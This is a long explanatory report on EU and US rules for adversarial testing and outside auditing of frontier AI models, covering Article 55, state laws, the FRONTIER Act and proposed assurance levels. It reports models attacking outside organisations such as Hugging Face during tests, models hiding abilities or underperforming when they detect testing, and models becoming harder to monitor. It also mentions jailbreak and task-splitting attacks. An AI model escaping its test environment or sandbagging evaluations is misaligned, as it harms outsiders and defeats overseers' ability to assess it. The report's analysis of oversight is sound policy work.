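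## 2024 to 2026: what European AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to conduct adversarial testing. This requirement, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

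### Who tests under Article 55, and how much

The law, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the developer to evaluate its model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A developer that wrote a red-teaming procedure but never carried it out would therefore break the law, although it might satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 by other means.

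Article 55 does not specify who must do the adversarial testing. A recital to the Act mentions internal or independent external testing, so the developer's own employees could apparently do all of it. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. The wording on adversarial testing does not require this, but Article 55 also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission could argue that they cannot do this properly without outsiders.

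The article sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts, and no share of attacks that a model must withstand. But the phrase "state of the art" still excludes some tests. For example, a provider that had two employees try phishing prompts for an afternoon would struggle to defend that test when its rivals hire experts for months.

A developer can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not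 sign.

### The Code of Practice, duty by duty

That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more specific than the Act. Suppose the phishing chatbot's developer has signed it and is about to release a new model.

The developer must evaluate the model for several severe risks, including help with cyberattacks. It can choose among red teaming, sets of test questions, and experiments that measure how much the model helps people do dangerous things. The testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's abilities. They must also reduce the chance that the model hides those abilities because it recognises a test.

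Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first applies if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, and the developer makes that comparison itself. The second applies if the developer cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. This exception could be used often because skilled testers are scarce, but the developer has to explain to the Commission's AI Office why no outsider took part.

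Both internal and external testers should get enough access, time and staff. Access can include the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a guide to how much time is enough for most risks, including designing the tests and analysing the results. That is a third of the 12 weeks that DORA requires for a test attack on a bank.

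The safeguards must also withstand attack. For the chatbot, testers would try to jailbreak the model and, if users can retrain it, to train the refusals away. The Code leaves it to the developer to define in advance how much risk it will accept, and the developer must hold back a model that exceeds this level. It has to justify the level, but a cautious developer could still hold back a model that another would release on the same test results.

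Developers have a separate duty to protect the model from theft. The developer decides which kinds of attacker it must keep out, and the Code lists protections that include security reviews and red-team tests of the developer's defences. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, so it might try to justify reviewing records instead of running a red-team test.

By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. The report must include any available reports from the external evaluators. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model's release, and the public may see only a summary.

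The report must also contain at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help an official understand the test, but they are a weak check on its result. If 1% of the chatbot's answers were harmful, the chance that five random examples would include one is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

An official would therefore see no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

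| Duty in the Code | Live test or record? | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Record | The developer |
| Model evaluations | Live test | The developer's staff or contractors |
| External evaluations | Live test, with two exceptions | Evaluators the developer appoints |
| Access, time and staffing | Both: they are conditions of the test, and the Model Report describes them | The developer |
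| Tests of safeguards | Live test | Internal and external testers |
| Security review | Both, though the developer can substitute other measures | Internal or external reviewers |
| Monitoring after release | Both: it can include user reports and further outside tests | The developer and outside evaluators |
| Model Report | Record | The developer |
| Reports of serious incidents | Record | The developer |

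The most important parts of the Code therefore require live tests. Its main weakness is that the AI Office learns about those tests mostly from documents the developer has written or collected.

### High-risk systems that vendors check themselves

The Act also regulates AI systems it classifies as high-risk because of how they are used, such as software that selects job applicants. The vendor of such software can usually assess it by "internal control", without an outside auditor. The vendor checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documents with the requirements for the product, and confirms that it designed the product as those documents describe.

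A few systems face an outside check. Vendors of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which may involve an outside body.

Vendors must still test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. The systems must also resist attacks such as tampered training data or inputs designed to mislead them. The Act does not explicitly require anyone to attempt those attacks on high-risk systems, although Article 55 does require this for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act covers many more risks than New York's hiring law, which requires an independent auditor to measure one kind of result, but the Act lets vendors of hiring software assess their own systems.

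Harmonised standards will largely determine how demanding that check is. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Most vendors would probably run an attack test if the cybersecurity standard required one, but many would only document a risk assessment if that were all it required.

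The standards are late. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package's recitals give the late standards as one reason for the postponement.

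The rules for stand-alone systems, including hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed. If the standards are not ready by then, vendors might have to interpret the Act's general wording themselves and certify that they have met it.

### From requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that is probably wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

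More than 30 companies received requests, but many may not have been asked about testing. Mondaq describes one set of requests on safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and another on copyright and training data. It gives the figure of more than 30 for the second set. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen told dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

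Accidents during testing had made the questions urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. These tests were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, unlike DORA tests, which attack live bank systems.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that developers did not always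 know what their own agents were doing.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet announced an evaluation of either company's models or a fine.

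The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If the exemption protected the companies, the Act would have a serious gap, since a model can evidently harm outsiders before its release.

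### When the Commission does the testing

The Act also lets the Commission itself test a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission does this.

The Commission first adopts a decision that specifies the access it needs and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the source code, the systems that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the developer would find it harder to learn which prompts they used and train the next version to refuse only those.

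The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one. This separates the evaluator from the company it examines, as random assignment did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

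The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach. In September, a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could also withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

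Whether these powers keep developers' tests honest depends on how often the Commission uses them. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million. If the Commission evaluates one model in ten, and an evaluation has an even chance of exposing a weak test, the expected fine for testing badly is at most:

0.1 × 0.5 × €600 million = €30 million

A developer that could release a popular model a month earlier by cutting its tests short might gain more than it would pay in fines. The threat of a recall adds to the deterrent, but the Commission would probably recall a widely used model only in an extreme case.

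These invented odds may be too pessimistic, because only a few companies develop the most powerful models. With enough skilled staff, the Commission could evaluate one model from each of them every year, which would be impossible for a regulator of factories or online shops. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), is building secure environments for testing models. An open letter described by Uuk urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

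The European Commission is also trying to improve the external tests that developers pay for. In July 2026 its AI Office proposed a system, described in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The proposal, which is not final, calls for evaluators to be free from a developer's financial influence, but this will be hard to achieve while developers pay them.

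In Gujarat, every auditor could expect a random re-check. The Commission, by contrast, can use its power to judge compliance only when a developer's information is insufficient. A developer with a complete and tidy Model Report might therefore expect to avoid a check, which would reward good records as much as good tests.

The power to investigate systemic risks is broader, and the Commission could use it for regular re-checks, rerunning a random sample of the tests in each Model Report on the same version of the model and comparing the results. If the developer reported that 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded and the Commission repeatedly measured 10%, the developer would have to explain the difference. The discovery of a new jailbreak, however, would not show that the developer had been careless.

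## 2024 to December 2026: what American AI audit laws and bills would check

European law requires the developer of a very powerful AI model to test it by attacking it, although officials learn about the attacks mostly from the developer's own documents. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require less. Each makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, and none requires an outside auditor to attack a model. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have a licensed examiner judge whether the framework is good enough.

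### How California lost its audit clause

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could change with the technology, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill that followed.

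The same senator, Scott Wiener, followed in 2025 with the narrower SB 53. Earlier drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), also required audits. Each year from 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement in the draft before the 5 September 2025 version, and Newsom signed the bill without it later that month.

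The clause California dropped would have had an auditor check whether the developer complied with its own rules. The official digest mentioned no testing by the auditor, so the audit might have been done entirely from records, without any adversarial testing.

The drafts also changed what developers had to publish. The digest of the earlier draft highlighted the requirement to describe "in specific detail" the procedures a developer used to test for catastrophic risk. The September digest instead highlighted how the developer incorporated national and international standards and industry practice. Large developers must still publish the results of their risk assessments, but readers may learn less about how the developers reached those results.

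The drafts do not show who asked for the audit clause to be removed. The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. The Alliance had raised concerns about another bill, saying that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*.

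SB 53's supporters, led by the Secure AI Project, said the bill put into practice the "trust but verify" principle of an expert report Newsom had commissioned. They also called its demands minimal compared with what developers already did voluntarily. Without the auditor, verification depends mostly on reports of serious incidents and on employees who come forward. The state must learn that a developer has broken its own framework before it can impose a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation.

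New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require an audit either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York law. It compares the current laws, so it does not show whether New York's legislators removed an audit clause or never included one.

### Auditors that nobody has to hire

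In September 2026, Newsom signed two more California bills on AI auditing on the same day. AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations.

SB 813 originally went much further, proposing that private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models and that certification protect developers in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described this protection as civil immunity. A digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) described a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

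Legislators then replaced the private certifiers with a state commission. By 2026, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The final law has neither the commission nor the presumption.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating verification organisations. The law expressly provides that no developer has to hire one.

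Sen. Jerry McNerney's law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. His office said the law established independent evaluations of AI, but an audit of this kind is closer to a SOC 2 report than to a red-team test. Organisations applying for designation must list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so a designated organisation could attack models if a customer asked.

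Developers may want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause refers to whether the audit was performed, not to its result, so a developer could benefit from an undemanding audit, although the other side's lawyers would presumably ask what the auditor had found.

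### What the Illinois auditor checks

On 7 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires developers to be audited if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template.

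From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must check compliance with one section of the law, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and protection of the model's weights. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

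The Act neither requires nor forbids the auditor to test a model. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but frontier AI has few settled ones. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", but may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. An auditor who wanted to run attacks would have to argue that "materials" includes access to the model.

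That argument would be strongest where the developer's framework contains a measurable commitment. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if fewer than 1% of a fixed set of 1,000 attacks succeed, and reports that two did. An auditor could rerun the set on the released version. If 50 attacks succeeded, the developer would need to explain why the result exceeded its promised limit of fewer than ten. If the framework committed the developer only to "appropriate testing", the auditor would have no such number to check.

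The fines give developers a reason to make vaguer promises. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the Act sets no fine for writing an undemanding framework. A developer that later weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics could at least object to the change.

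### The two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal system in a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a federal AI centre would have licensed the organisations that examined developers. The two representatives and four colleagues introduced the relevant part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

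The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains two outside examinations for developers of different sizes:

- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, needs a yearly compliance audit. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, but the auditor also gets access to staff and systems.
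- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, also needs a licensed verification organisation. This verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, and reports at least every six months.

The bill calls safeguards adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One way to apply the test is to compare the benefits, B, with the chance of a catastrophe, p, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

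B > p × L

Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and could help someone start a pandemic costing $5 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that is 1%, an expected loss of $50 billion, and fails if it is 3%, an expected loss of $150 billion. The result changes at 2%, but no red-team test can measure such a chance that precisely. The Ware task force's plan to calculate the chance of a leak ran into the same difficulty. The bill does not prescribe this formula. A verifier could reasonably demand a wider margin, and many people would refuse a 1% chance of a pandemic whatever the benefits.

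The bill defines an assessment as a "review" and does not say that the verifier must attack the model. Applicants for a licence must explain their benchmarks and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find the whole plan adequate. The Under Secretary must also write minimum requirements for assessments, which could make red-team tests compulsory or let a verifier rely largely on documents.

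In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a co-founder of Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, calls verification an "independent crash test" of AI products. The article discusses the wider Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's sections on verification do not guarantee such a test, though a strict Under Secretary could require one.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. Similar re-checks kept pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but the bill does not require the re-checks to be random, routine or carried out by a different verifier.

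### The texts side by side

The table compares what each text says about outside examination. AB 1405 has no column because it deals with registering auditors.

| Clause | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 813 (voluntary) | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner checks | No outside audit required | Internal controls, processes or systems | Compliance with the Act's section on frameworks | Compliance with the developer's framework | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
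| Whose standard | The developer writes its own framework | State law and standards the agency identifies | The Act's ten subjects and the developer's framework | The developer's framework, which must meet federal minimums | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, with federal rules to add detail |
| Must or may the examiner test the model? | No examiner | May, by agreement | May, if compliance depends on it | May, if compliance depends on it | May, and federal rules could say must |
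| Access | None set for auditors | By agreement | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who chooses and pays | No examiner | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Publication | Framework and transparency reports | No duty to publish the audit | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | As for the audit, but officials get the report when the developer does |
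| Consequence of a bad result | No audit result, but California can fine a developer for breaking its framework | None set by the law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Recommended repairs, and referral to the Commerce Secretary if catastrophe is imminent |

Because the federal penalty would apply daily, a developer that broke its framework for 30 days would face a maximum of $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

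The version of the results that officials see would also depend on the measure. In Illinois, the state emergency agency and the attorney general receive the auditor's report with the developer's redactions, and the Act gives them no clear right to the full version. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.

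### A weak framework, followed perfectly

Suppose a very large developer writes a framework that treats biological weapons as a severe risk. Before each release, two employees spend an afternoon asking the model how to make such a weapon. If neither gets complete working instructions, the company releases the model. An outside consultant then spends an hour reading the employees' report. The framework covers all ten of the Illinois subjects and describes the testing honestly, and the company follows every step.

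An auditor under the Illinois law could confirm that the framework is public, that the two employees ran the test, that the consultant read the report and that a senior manager approved the release. The auditor would probably conclude that the company had substantially complied. The Act doesn't prohibit the auditor from adding that an afternoon is far too short, but this company has complied, and the Act calls for recommendations on improving compliance.

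The auditor would have firmer grounds to fail the company if it had exaggerated its testing. The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that called the afternoon "extensive expert testing" could therefore fail the audit for a misleading statement, a risk it avoids by describing the testing honestly.

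The compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act would reach much the same conclusion about whether the company followed its framework. But the framework itself might be unlawful, because under the bill, the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements have not been written, so it is unclear whether two employees and an afternoon would meet them.

The licensed verifier could say that the framework is inadequate. It might recommend that biologists spend two months attacking the model, including a version without safeguards. The company would have 14 days to say what it had done or would do, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on that answer. The company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included the verifier's opinion within 30 days of receiving the original report.

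The company might still be able to release the model. The bill would fine companies for failures such as refusing access or not responding to the verifier, but not simply for having an inadequate framework. Federal rules could require some repairs. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A serious danger that was not imminent might lead only to a published objection, possibly with redactions, though a future plaintiff might use it against the company.

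This framework is also easy to criticise because readers can see that its test is too short. A problem would be harder to spot if a developer's experts attacked a model for six months and found nothing because the model performs below its ability when it detects a test. That developer's framework might look excellent, and a verifier would probably need to run its own attacks to discover the problem. The bill leaves open whether verifiers would have to do so.

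### Capture, cost and the shortage of verifiers

Developers choose and pay their auditors under all of these texts that provide for an audit. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The FRONTIER Act does the same for its compliance auditors. These rules stop the crudest forms of bribery, but the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's work. Even Gujarat's old rules required a change of auditors, but neither of these texts does.

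The market for verifiers would also be small. Few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years. If a verifier had two such clients, losing one could halve its income. To address this, the bill would require licensed verifiers to show their independence from the AI industry and report where their money comes from. It would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the market is competitive and independent.

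Verifiers would have one strong reason to be strict: the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified were found to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, and the developer had ignored the recommendation. Verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find in the report, but this is less dangerous than failing to report weaknesses.

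The FRONTIER Act otherwise protects verifiers from lawsuits. If a model they assessed contributes to a catastrophe, injured people or their families can sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Plaintiffs must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules cannot be found to have committed it. Edelman suggested making certifiers pay when their negligence misled people, but the bill rules out negligence suits after a catastrophe, presumably because few firms would accept liability for a pandemic.

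Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses people to judge whether frameworks are adequate without writing technical standards into law. Fathom also welcomes it, as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Fathom has an interest in the outcome, because its co-founder says in the Washington Examiner that he and his colleagues developed the idea. His criticism that the state laws leave developers "grading their own homework" is still fair, since even the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer followed the framework it wrote for itself.

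The thresholds limit the barrier to entry that critics fear, in which audits burden new companies more than established ones. If an audit cost $5 million, a hypothetical and deliberately high figure, a company just above the Illinois threshold would pay 1% of its yearly revenue. A company just large enough for the federal compliance audit would pay $15 million for three yearly audits, or 1.5% of the $1 billion it had spent on AI. These are real costs, but they would seldom decide whether a company could compete. A shortage of auditors could do more harm if established developers had already hired the good ones.

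A shortage of qualified auditors could also delay verification. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on work, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late December. If the first suitable licence followed in April 2028, developers would have until April 2029 to hire a verifier. Britain's c:cure scheme ran short of qualified auditors, and people who can judge the safety of frontier models are probably scarcer.

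### The companies and the White House accord

The leading developers have supported much of the framework the three states share, but that doesn't show they would accept a demanding audit. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had removed the audit clause. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as a foundation for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Illinois audit goes beyond that framework.

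The White House's accord of 29 September 2026 also has a clause on an external auditor or evaluator. The choice matters because only an evaluator would normally test the models. The accord is voluntary, so a company cannot be fined under it for picking the easier examination or letting the promise lapse. The promises that developers made to the White House in 2023 had the same weakness. The accord may still make it more awkward for a company to oppose outside examination in Congress.

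### Prospects after the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act would largely replace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The largest developers would then face a verifier who could question their frameworks, which no state now requires. But a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would not have to undergo the federal audit, and might no longer have to undergo the Illinois one.

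The bill is unlikely to become law in 2026. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. The Congress elected in November meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, so it could find supporters in either party, but a new Congress could also keep the ban on state laws and weaken the verification.

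The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first audits are due in 2028, and California must publish its criteria for verifiers by that same year. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law required equivalent audits and incident reports. Unless Congress acts first, the first compulsory audits of American frontier developers will check whether the developers followed frameworks they wrote themselves.

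## 2026: outside evaluators and private audit standards

The American laws and bills would let an auditor judge a frontier AI developer without attacking its models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors proposed a more demanding audit that would include such attacks and also examine how the whole company makes decisions. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduces the institute behind the proposal, a non-profit think tank he co-founded to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

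Many of the co-authors worked for organisations that could expect business from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test AI models. That gives them an interest in the proposal, although few people outside such organisations have the experience to write one.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. Suppose an auditor attacks the public version of the phishing chatbot and finds that its safeguards hold. This result could still mislead a reader in several ways:

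- The company may run other versions, such as an internal one with no filters or one it retrained for a large customer.
- It may change the public version later, for example by loosening a filter or connecting the chatbot to users' email accounts.
- The chatbot may refuse to write a phishing email in a single conversation, but help with one when another program splits the job into harmless-looking steps.
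- A thief may copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without any filters.

The IBM module that stored banks' encryption keys failed in a similar way, through software outside the evaluation.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would examine the company's models, computing hardware and governance together. They would check how the company uses its hardware, because any use it couldn't account for could point to an undisclosed training run. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harms such as users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. In each area, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, whereas the Illinois audit is mostly limited to the company's own policies.

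Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing to be at the core of misuse and security audits, an approach they take from penetration testing. Auditors would choose their own methods and decide what counts as a failure. The developer would have to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's prompts without consent, since a model trained on those prompts would probably do well on the test.

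### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. A higher level gives the auditor more access and requires less trust in the company. The costs are the researchers' rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Testing | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the option to turn filters off; selected documents | Dangerous-capability tests and limited red teaming | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
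| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, logs, safety documents and incident records; staff interviews | Extensive red teaming, and repeats of a sample of the company's own tests | That the sample is typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Every model in full, training data, and internal messages about safety | As below, plus constant automated monitoring of models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
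| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | As below, plus attacks on the auditors' own verification tools | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding is narrow, because the auditor would probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to elicit and would not know about a second model the company had not disclosed.

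AAL-2 auditors would repeat some of the company's internal tests to see whether it ran them as described. Gujarat's pollution regulator used re-checks of this kind on its auditors. Suppose a developer reports 100 tests and has misreported five of them. If the auditor repeats ten at random, the chance of picking at least one of the five is:

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

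The auditor would more likely than not miss all five. Repeating 30 tests would raise the chance of catching at least one to about 84%, at roughly three times the cost. Repeating tests also catches only misreporting. If the company's tests were too easy, the auditor would get the same reassuring results, which is why AAL-2 adds extensive red teaming designed by the auditor.

The AAL levels define attacks less exactly than the Common Criteria, whose vulnerability-analysis levels specify how strong an attacker a product must withstand. "Extensive" red teaming could mean 50 hours or 5,000, so two auditors could both report an AAL-2 audit after making very different efforts to break the model. A reader would need to know the hours spent and the methods used.

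Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought auditors could be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They imagine governments using AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word. Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels for companies large enough to fall under the Illinois law.

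An audit at any level can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. The researchers therefore want auditors to state which version and settings each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when these change. Vendors complained for decades about certificates that covered only one version of a product. Automated monitoring might speed up re-certification, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger it.

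### Who would audit the auditors

The researchers propose an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. It could inspect auditors' work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. A second auditor with the same access could also repeat an audit so that the overseer could compare the two audits.

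They want private organisations to carry out most audits because few governments can hire enough specialists or change their methods as fast as developers do. They also think it risky to give one institution too much power over AI. But they accept that private auditors without public oversight could perform "compliance theater".

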